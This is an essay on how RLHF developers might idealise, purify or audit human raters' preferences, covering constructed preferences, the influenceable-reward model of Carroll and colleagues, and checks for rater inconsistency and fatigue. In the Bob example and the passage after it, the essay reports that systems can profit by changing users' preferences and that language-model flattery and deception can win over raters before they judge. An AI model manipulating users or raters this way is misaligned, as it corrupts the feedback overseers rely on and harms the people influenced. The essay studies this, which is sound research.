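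Carlsmith then imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that the present Carlsmith cannot understand, and it regards a world of happy puppies as a grave mistake. It might be seeing something precious, or its values might have become alien. A smaller case raises the same doubt. A novel containing no falsehoods turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to them. The novel might give the altruist an insight or brainwash them, and either way they will call it an insight once they have read it. A rule of distrusting any influence that would have worked whatever its content would not rule out this novel, which works because of its content.

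Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure:

- It could be fixed without reference to the person. Full information is the best candidate, but it leaves open how to resolve conflicts between values, and the result may depend on the order in which the person learns things.
- The person's present attitudes could fix it. People are often torn about how they ought to reflect, and some would choose a procedure that shuts out inconvenient facts. If their present choice is final, they cannot be mistaken about it.
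- Their idealised attitudes could fix it. This is circular, and it is not enough that a procedure should win the approval of those who have gone through it, because successful brainwashing would pass that test too.

We can always imagine a longer or more careful procedure. Even if ten copies of a person could settle a question by thinking for a thousand years, a hundred copies thinking for longer might reach a different answer.

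Defenders of idealised values can hope that most reasonable procedures for idealising a person converge. Where the procedures differ, defenders can accept some vagueness, as people do about who counts as bald. Broad agreement among the versions of a person can still rule things out, and Carlsmith grants that hardly any plausible version would devote their life to eating bricks. Relying on convergence is riskier for someone with firm convictions, who may lose exactly what they care about by deferring to a process of reflection, than for someone unsure of their values, who has little to lose. Carlsmith concludes that imagined selves can serve as advisers, and that the actual person has to choose which of them to listen to.

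Modest idealisation avoids the galaxy-sized brain, but the developer still has to choose a procedure. A rater may reach a different verdict after twenty minutes, an hour or a night's sleep. A puzzle like the one about the novel arises in rating work too. A rater who changes their mind after an hour with a persuasive AI assistant may have learned something or may have given in to rhetoric. Similarly, Irving and Askell expected their own proposal, in which two AI systems debate before a human judge, to correct the biases of a strong judge and magnify those of a weak one.

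### How far to go from the actual rater

Yudkowsky's rule for ordinary life suggests one limit on how far to idealise a rater's judgement. He held that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict one another badly and are too inclined to interfere for others' own good. By the same rule, a careful verdict would count as the rater's own only if the rater would accept it after a short explanation. A developer should also ask raters before they reflect, for instance by asking which verdict should count if an hour's thought changes their mind. Asking only afterwards would again use the judgement that a procedure produced to approve that procedure.

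The rule relies on present attitudes, so it faces Carlsmith's objection that a rater may be wrong about which conditions to trust. The rule also excludes sound conclusions that take years of training to appreciate. Irving and Askell mention medical malpractice, where a correct answer may need detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. For such questions, a developer would do better to find a trained rater than to guess what a lay rater would conclude after training.

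When reasonable versions of the same person disagree, the developer can decline to choose between them. Irving and Askell thought that an AI system could usually look for an action acceptable to either version, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. Yudkowsky similarly wanted an early system to stop and call a programmer when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. He also gave distant selves more power to forbid than to command. If they valued cheesecake greatly for reasons nobody today could understand, that would be a reason to protect existing cheesecakes but hardly a reason to bake more. A developer could likewise use a careful verdict that raters do not understand to withhold reward from an answer, but not to grant it. A chatbot cannot always wait for further deliberation, though, since a person who asks about chest pain needs a reply.

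Some raters will see both of their verdicts, hear the explanation and still prefer the hurried one. Under Yudkowsky's rule for friends, the hurried verdict is then the one to use. On Railton's account the rater could still be mistaken, as Lonnie would be if he were told about his dehydration and still asked for milk.

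## Deciding what to do when a person's states disagree

A rater who gives one verdict in a hurry and another after an hour's thought may have had no settled preference before being asked. RLHF methods assume instead that labels reflect one true reward function plus noise, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. On that assumption, better conditions reveal the rater's preference, and correcting biased answers recovers it. If people form many of their preferences while answering, both approaches need a different justification.

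### Preferences that people build while answering

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment with pairs of bets. One bet in a typical pair offered a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. The two bets had almost equal average payoffs. Many participants chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the sum they could win, because a price is also a sum of money, whereas people choosing between bets give more weight to the chance of winning.

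Raters could reverse their preferences in the same way, since they choose between two answers in some tasks and score each answer in others. A rater might choose the shorter answer but give the longer one a higher score.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a similar result from 1990. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Every student could leave with either the mug or the money, so the options were identical. The median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among those who already had it. Losing a mug apparently feels worse than failing to gain one. The gap shows that the framing influenced the students, but not whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

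A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, based on whatever the question makes salient. In 1999 John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade compared measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the preferences are built during questioning instead of dug up. They proposed a "building code", a set of guidelines for questioning people so that they construct their preferences well. For example, a good procedure would help people understand the options and keep the most conspicuous feature from deciding everything. The code also depends on the purpose. A company that wants to predict which answers users will click on should reproduce the hurry in which they click, while a company deciding how its system should behave has reason to slow people down.

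A developer can justify careful labels by defending how the rater formed the verdict, without appealing to a hidden preference. Because the developer chose that procedure, they share responsibility for the verdict. Subtracting a bias afterwards is harder to justify because it needs a neutral point. Averaging over both reading orders provides one for order effects, but there is none for the effect of ownership on the price people put on a mug. Subtracting the effect of owning it gives $3.12, and subtracting the effect of not owning it gives $7.12.

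Many preferences are stable, and developers can find the unstable ones by asking the same question in different forms. Some errors are also obvious. Infante and colleagues give the example of customers who buy exactly the same energy from a more expensive supplier.

### The rational agent inside the person

Economists faced this problem when experiments showed that people choose inconsistently. Many responded by treating the inconsistent choices as mistakes, working out what the person would have preferred without the mistakes, and judging policies by those preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this approach preference purification. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard is close to the full-information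 accounts of well-being.

Infante and colleagues object that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent perceives and does. Economists assume that the inner agent reasons well and has consistent preferences, without offering a psychological explanation of how it does so.

To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by following it. Removing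 every defect in Joe's reasoning would then leave the effect of position in place. If rationality required SuperReasoner to have a fixed preference, he could invent one, but that would hardly show that Joe already had it.

Reflection can make a person consistent without showing that the result was there before. The statistician Leonard Savage once considered two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain sum.
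- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the chance of $2.5 million.

These preferences conflict with Savage's own theory of rational choice. He redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice. The remaining question was whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had found a third inclination, felt surer of it and followed it. Nothing shows that he would have made the same choice if he had reflected on the problem in another way. Similarly, a careful label may record a view that the rater is happy to stand by, even though careful thought could also have produced a different one.

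Correcting biases afterwards faces a more direct challenge. In 2001 Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed fitting a model of how people distort probabilities and overweight losses, then replacing the distorted values with those a rational chooser would have. Infante and colleagues ask what error the patient made. The survey stated the probabilities, and someone who has just read that a risk is 1% does not believe it is something else. The model fits the patient's choices as if they came from false beliefs, but that fit is little evidence of how the patient reasoned.

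They do accept a more modest version, which they call regularisation. An economic model of unemployment may require every job seeker to have one home address, although some people have two and others none. The modeller assigns an address without claiming to have discovered where the person really lives. The doctor could likewise make the patient's answers consistent to reach a decision. Developers have to do something similar, because a reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a rater with circular preferences. A developer who subtracts a bias can defend the result as a workable summary, but needs further evidence to claim that it is what the rater really wanted.

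Hausman disputed the critique's claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying purified preferences. He also said that, unlike the behavioural economists, he treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person and does not think satisfying them constitutes well-being. On this view, an analyst who sets aside a distorted preference is discarding weak evidence, which does not seem to require assuming an inner agent. This defence suits raters who judge on someone else's behalf. For example, a label on a medical answer is evidence about whether the answer would help a patient, and an exhausted rater's label is worse evidence.

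*The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) offers another defence of purifying preferences, based on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). Purified preferences can then describe what consistency would require of someone, without implying that a rational agent inside them already has those preferences. But there may be several ways to be consistent. A person who would sell a mug for no less than $7 but pay no more than $3 to get one could become consistent by settling on either figure, or on $5.

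### Respecting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options using only a person's choices, without trying to infer hidden preferences. Roughly, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person chooses x under some conditions and y under others, the rule does not rank them, and anyone using it must accept the ambiguity. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more pairs of options without overruling a choice.

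The rule requires separating the options from the conditions under which people choose them. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, the colour matters to the person in the same way whoever chooses, so it belongs to the option. The time of the choice, the default and the wording of the question are conditions of choosing. Hunger can belong to the option, because it changes what eating is like. Similarly, a user's grief belongs to the option when a rater judges an answer, because the user will read the answer while grieving. The rater's own mood is a condition of judging.

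Some conditions may deserve no weight, and the rule allows an analyst to exclude them. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of situations that confuse or manipulate the person, but they want each exclusion to be justified. The person's choices alone cannot always provide that justification. Suppose someone picks one option the day before and another on the day. The earlier choice might be better because temptation was far away, or the later one might be better because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is near.

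Applying "never" literally to labels would leave nearly all answers unranked, because raters sometimes make mistakes. A developer could instead rank one answer above another only if it wins a clear majority of comparisons under every admissible condition. The rater described earlier chose the long answer A in 55% of comparisons when hurried and the better answer B in 73% when given time. A and B therefore remain unranked unless the developer excludes hurried comparisons, in which case B ranks above A.

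The rule therefore permits filtering out labels from an excluded condition. It does not permit adjusting scores, because subtracting 1.2 points from A puts B first even when most of the labels favour A. It permits idealised conditions only if the developer can justify them as the admissible ones. If several sets of conditions seem equally good, the rater has to judge under each. Leaving a pair out of the data does not make the system neutral about it, because the reward model will still score both answers using what it has learned from other pairs.

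In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim writes that he no longer agrees with some of his earlier positions, including some from his work with Rangel.

### Calm and aroused selves

The economist George Loewenstein described how people in a calm, "cold" state are poor at predicting what they will want in a "hot" state such as hunger, pain, craving or sexual arousal, and vice versa. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues discuss, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. This happened even when delivery was at the same time of day, so their hunger when choosing was no help in predicting what they would want the following week.

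Judgments people make when calm and comfortable can be mistaken, even if they don't regret them later. For example, a comfortable person can underestimate how much pain matters to someone who is in it. Some states also lead people to trust the judgments they make in them. An angry person may think that anger shows the matter as it is and that calm is a kind of indifference, but once calm, the same person thinks the anger was a distortion. Asking the rater which state to trust doesn't settle the disagreement, since the answer depends on when the developer asks.

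If the developer simply pools the labels, the ranking of answers depends on the work schedule. Suppose that a rater prefers a gentle answer by 1 point when calm and a blunt answer by 1 point when irritated. If 70% of the labels come from calm hours, the gentle answer wins about 59% of comparisons and the reward model ranks it first. If a new schedule cuts the calm share to 40%, the blunt answer wins about 55%, even though the rater's preferences in each state are the same.

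### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such conflicts mathematically. The standard model of a system that acts over time contains a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads to each new situation, and one reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes any preference, belief or emotion that affects how the person evaluates what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change the person's state. The model is "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach.

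In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 and doing nothing at +10. Influenced Bob rates the content at +100 and doing nothing at −100. Each version applies these ratings to every moment, including those that the other version will live through. Over ten steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

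| Policy | Rated by natural Bob | Rated by influenced Bob | Rated by whichever Bob is present at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Always show the content | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

No policy is best for both Bobs. Adding up each moment's rating favours converting him, though it may look like a fair compromise. The system loses 100 points once and then gains 100 at every later step, so conversion has the higher total from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period implicitly optimise for a total of this kind.

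Someone might reply that if conversion were really so bad, natural Bob would have rated it far below −100. Influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two would escalate without end.

Ordinary RLHF has a related weakness because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues compare this to letting the person's final state evaluate everything that came before. By that standard, converting Bob is the best policy even when there is only one step. They suggest that flattery and deception by language models can be understood this way, since both can win over a rater before they judge.

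Letting the person's initial state decide also has a problem. If the system learned its reward function when Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and pull him back if he began to change his mind. Retraining the system at intervals might not help, because by then Bob would ask it to keep doing the same thing.

### Choosing one state to judge the others

A developer who thinks that one state is the right judge can evaluate everything by that state's reward function, an approach Carroll and colleagues call "privileged reward". They include Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in this category, along with bias correction, which privileges the preferences that remain once the modeller has explained some choices as errors. Both remedies are thus attempts to reach a privileged state, either by putting the rater into it through ideal conditions or by calculating what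 the rater would say there.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that either can succeed completely, although a developer can at least give raters rest and time.

Choosing the state requires a normative judgement about what ought to count, and the ratings alone cannot supply it. Carroll and colleagues show why with a second example that has the same numbers as the first. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates the nudge at −100. Once it has energised her, she rates it at +100 and wants to be nudged even when she is tired and objects.

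Many people would side with natural Bob, who does not want the system's influence, and with energised Diana, who is glad of it. Since the ratings are the same in both cases, any rule that uses only the ratings must treat the cases alike. People who side with both are relying on views about conspiracy theories and exercise that are not in the ratings. Even the view about Diana is open to dispute, since she might reasonably want her trainer to leave her alone.

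Privileging one of a person's states also does not keep the person in it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. He will come to dislike the life, but the system will keep encouraging him to write because it still evaluates outcomes by his former ambition.

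The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people who expect to change should take a weighted average of what their different selves value. If Bob's two selves get equal weight, showing the content averages 0 over the ten steps and doing nothing averages −450, so the system should convert him. Doing nothing scores higher only if natural Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. Averaging also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, and influenced Bob could change the result by rating everything more extremely.

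### Acting only where every state agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that accepts a policy only if, in every cognitive state the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the accepted policies, the system should choose one that it cannot improve by the person's ratings in one state without making it worse by their ratings in another. The rule does not add up ratings from different states, so the ratings need not share a scale.

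In the debate about nudging, L. A. Paul and Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing the person's preferences, and he asked for the person's agreement both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues extend this idea by requiring the person to agree in every state that a system might bring about over many steps.

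The rule still allows some influence. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, Taylor would think staying stuck is the worst option. The rule therefore allows a system to persuade Taylor to take up either career.

Bob's system and Diana's trainer, on the other hand, may only do nothing. If Diana would have been grateful for exercise, the rule has deprived her of it. This problem is particularly serious for tutoring and therapy, where changing the person is the purpose. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They add that if inaction is the only policy that passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build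 the system at all.

A state also gets a veto merely because the system could bring it about. For example, every policy needs Influenced Bob's approval, even though he doesn't exist until the system creates him.

The rule is also hard to apply to chatbots, because refusing to answer a question affects the person who asked it. A developer could use the system's current answer as the baseline and reward a new answer only if raters in every state prefer it. A corrected date would pass. But the irritated rater would block a change from the blunt answer to the gentle one, and the calm rater would block the reverse, so the system would keep giving whichever answer it gave before. To change that, the developer would have to decide that irritation disqualifies a rater, and the calm rater's agreement would not be enough to justify that decision.

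## Checking a set of judgements for distortion

To find out whether tiredness or the wording of a question has affected the raters, a developer has to ask again under different conditions and compare the results. One label per item is not enough, because someone who knows the subject, someone who picked the first answer to save time and someone with no opinion can all give the same label.

Survey researchers routinely check judgements for distortion. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes RLHF as partly survey research, because developers select raters, instruct them and combine their answers, and also as content moderation, because the result determines what a system may produce. The researchers conclude that RLHF falls short of survey standards, for instance in defining what a question measures and whose views the raters represent. Much of their evidence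 comes from OpenAI's public documents since 2017, which would not show checks that the company ran but did not publish.

### The checks and the faults they reveal

The simplest check is to repeat an item later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents apparently gave non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

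In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

A real preference can produce rates this low. If a rater chooses A with probability p each time, two independent choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A rater who chooses the better answer 73% of the time repeats their choice only 61% of the time. The participants could also switch to "about the same", which lowered their agreement further. The 59% is therefore weak evidence of non-attitudes.

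Rewording a question while keeping its substance reveals preferences that depend on the phrasing. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements, and adds that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones. The two versions have to be equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues warn against comparing "Is this response accurate?" with "Is this response accurate and complete?", because the longer question adds a criterion.

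Swapping the order of two answers reveals raters who settle for the first acceptable one, or who favour whatever they read last. In the data for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the answer shown second by 5.1%, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers, so the preference might reflect quality. Showing the same pair in both orders rules out that explanation. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in many languages, did this for 10% of its comparisons, and human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time.

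A developer can combine checks to save money. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw some pairs of answers again after a delay and in reverse order. If their judgements stay the same, neither time nor order matters much, but if they change, the cause is unclear. The study also included pairs of identical answers to test attention, and raters gave these the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases.

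Asking raters to justify their choices is a poor substitute for having them judge again. In an experiment for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers, and the researchers secretly swapped the recorded choice in four trials per person. Thirty-nine people missed all four swaps, and some participants gave reasons for the answer they had rejected.

None of these checks detects a rater who consistently misreads the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can stick to their own reading and pass every test of repetition, wording and order.

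To find such differences, the developer has to compare how groups of raters use the criterion. As *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains, a question works equally well across groups if people with the same level of the thing it measures tend to answer alike, regardless of group. Suppose that raters in two countries score answers alike for accuracy and clarity, but raters in one country find consoling answers much more helpful. The two groups may understand the word "helpful" differently, or they may want different things from a chatbot. A statistical test can flag the difference but can't show which explanation is right, though interviews with raters can help. The developer might personalise the system if the groups want different things, but needs to rewrite the question if they understand the word differently. Detailed instructions can make the groups agree, but only by imposing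 one interpretation of the word on both.

Repeating items is the cheapest of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But twenty repeats give only a rough measure of one rater. Someone whose true self-agreement rate is 68% will typically score within about 10 points of it, so a reasonable rater can look much like one who answers at random. The pooled rate for all raters is more reliable. Repeating 20 to 30% of the items after a week or two and adding group comparisons and interviews roughly doubles the cost of the labels.

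### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four kinds, each with its own treatment:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion and answers because the task demands it | Large swings on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever is salient | Different ratings of equivalent content that people could reasonably judge in several ways | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
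| Measurement artefact | The rater misunderstands the task or does not read the answer | Ratings that make no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, even if it is not fully settled | Similar answers across time and wording, in line with the rater's related views | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

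One objection is that the usual statistical models could account for all this with extra parameters, such as a separate β for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a noise model would make it harder to distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative only for a particular wording.

The right correction also depends on what raters do when they have no opinion. Suppose that 80% of labels come from raters who choose A 73% of the time and the rest are chosen at random. A then wins about 68% of comparisons, and the fitted gap between the scores falls from 1 to about 0.8. The reward model underestimates A's lead but still ranks it first. If the raters without an opinion all pick the longer answer instead, their labels add a bias, and enough of these labels can change the ranking.

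### Results from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The answers were not identical in 71 of the 136, so the researchers narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same.

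They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. A chatbot that only repeated the user's words scored 47 once and 1 another time.

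These proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the researchers selected cases in which the scores conflicted. The classification also depends on their own view of what people could have opinions about. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. A rater who had stopped paying attention could also have given conflicting scores.

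The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and in 17% of cases a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful by the researchers' criteria, but in 8% of cases the rater scored the milder one more than 15 points higher.

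The averages help to separate noise from bias. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences nearly cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, 24% of raters did the same, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding raters would not remove that 15-point gap. It may be an effect of wording. But it was one researcher who decided that the two requests were equivalent, and raters may have thought "ignoring alarms" really was worse than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

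Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction by calculating an inconsistency ratio for each rater. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and divided the variation in a rater's scores within each theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as in general. The less consistent half of the raters were more lenient, scoring the prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

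According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by more than 13 points. The details of the analysis suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6. For the verdicts, Li and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of only inconsistent raters did so on 11. The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 prompts out of 150, but filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only the 17, or about 11%. They had also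 deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, on which a small shift can change the majority.

The ratio also may not measure unreliability. Li and colleagues included prompts that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. A rater who separates a parent's question about children from a predator's will have a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt about children a 90. The link between consistency and strictness could then arise partly because some raters condemn whole topics. If so, filtering would remove the people who were drawing distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on their measures improves a reward model. Before using the ratio to exclude anyone, a developer should check it against repeated ratings of the same prompts by the same rater.

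### Distortions that raters share

Repeating an item does not reveal a bias if the rater is in the same state both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a reward model learns from a mixture of judgements made in different states. The hypothesis comes with a plan for an audit but no data yet. If f is the share of labels from raters in an altered state, such as tiredness, the share of labels favouring A is:

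P(A) = (1 − f) × P(A when rested) + f × P(A when tired)

Suppose that rested raters choose A over B 40% of the time and tired raters do so 70% of the time. If tired raters supply 60% of the labels, A wins 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 58% of comparisons, although rested raters prefer B. Collecting more labels from this mix makes the wrong result more likely, as the chance that A gets the majority rises from about 79% with 25 independent labels to 95% with 101 and nearly 100% with 1,001. A wins most comparisons whenever tired raters supply more than a third of the labels.

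Consistency checks can mislead the developer here. If raters repeat the comparison in the same state, tired raters agree with themselves 58% of the time and rested raters 52%, because the tired raters' preference is further from an even split. A developer who kept the most consistent raters would tend to keep the tired ones. Testing the reward model on labels held back from training would not reveal the distortion either, since those labels come from the same raters in the same conditions.

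Developers often hire raters in teams that share a vendor, a schedule and the same distressing material, so their states may change together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey sampling to show how such correlation reduces the information in the labels. The formula divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' judgements. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the typical error in an estimate near 50% rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters. The correlation does not change the size of the bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure.

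The hypothesis is that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that validate a distressed user immediately and are slow to suggest help. The stress might carry over from other jobs, such as labelling violent content for safety filters, or come from the conversations the raters are comparing. Public evidence of strain is mainly about content moderators, with little about people who compare chatbot answers.

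If the hypothesis is right, raters' preferences should drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, and raters who work under the same conditions should drift together. If preferences stay stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Developers rarely publish the work histories needed to check this, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing the trained models instead. They would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how early validation appears in an answer.

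Such an audit could find that some models console users more than others without showing that tired or distressed raters were the cause. The planned pilot could not even detect an effect of human fatigue on ratings, because it compares three versions of Tulu 3, a model whose preference training used ratings by GPT-4o. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot only as a test of their measurements, and say that finding the cause would require data on the raters or controlled experiments.

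A developer has access to those raters and could test this directly. It could give them the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift, choosing at random which items each rater sees first. Without random assignment, the labels might change only because harder items arrive late in the day. The developer would need about 40 independent labels in each state for an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point difference in the example, and about 1,600 in each to detect a 5-point change in how often raters choose the longer answer. It would take experiments with tired or stressed people to know whether fatigue and stress change judgement enough to justify this expense.

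## Improving the rater's state: time, rest and mood

Researchers have published little direct evidence on how hurry, tiredness or mood affects people who compare chatbot answers. Most of the evidence comes from other judgements, such as internet users rating headlines, volunteers picking stocks and parole boards deciding who goes free. When a judgement has no right answer, experimenters can't count errors, so they can show that a person's state changed the verdicts but not which state produced better ones.

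### Time to think again

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked 1,012 online participants whether each of 16 political headlines from social media accurately described a real event. Half of the headlines were true, and each half included some that suited Democrats and some that suited Republicans. Roughly 600 participants judged each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds, about the average reading time, and had to keep a pattern of five dots in memory. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. The other participants judged each headline once, without the time limit or memory task.

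After reflecting, participants accepted fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. If the reported regression coefficients use false headlines as the baseline, which fits these results, reflection cut the odds of accepting a false headline by about a third. If 30% of people accepted a false headline in haste, about 23% would then accept it after reflection.

Participants favoured headlines that suited their own side, but just as much before reflection as after it. This doesn't fit the rival theory that people reason to defend their political identity, which predicts that more thought should make them more partisan. It is some evidence that extra time won't make raters more biased towards their own side when they judge answers on political topics.

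Reflection did not fully undo the effect of a hurried first answer. On headlines that went against their politics, people who answered quickly and then reconsidered ended up less accurate than people who answered once without hurrying. The same happened in a pretest with 623 people and politically neutral headlines. A developer who wants careful labels should therefore let raters think from the start, since a fast first answer may make the later one slightly worse. The experiment removed the deadline and the memory task together, so it does not show whether hurried raters need more time or fewer distractions.

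Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, used instructions instead of a deadline. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, they saw which stocks four experts expected to do well and how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told 67 participants to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and 61 to reflect and take their time. The quick group averaged 5.6 seconds per choice and chose the statistically better stock 87% of the time, while the reflective group averaged 9.2 seconds and chose it 91% of the time.

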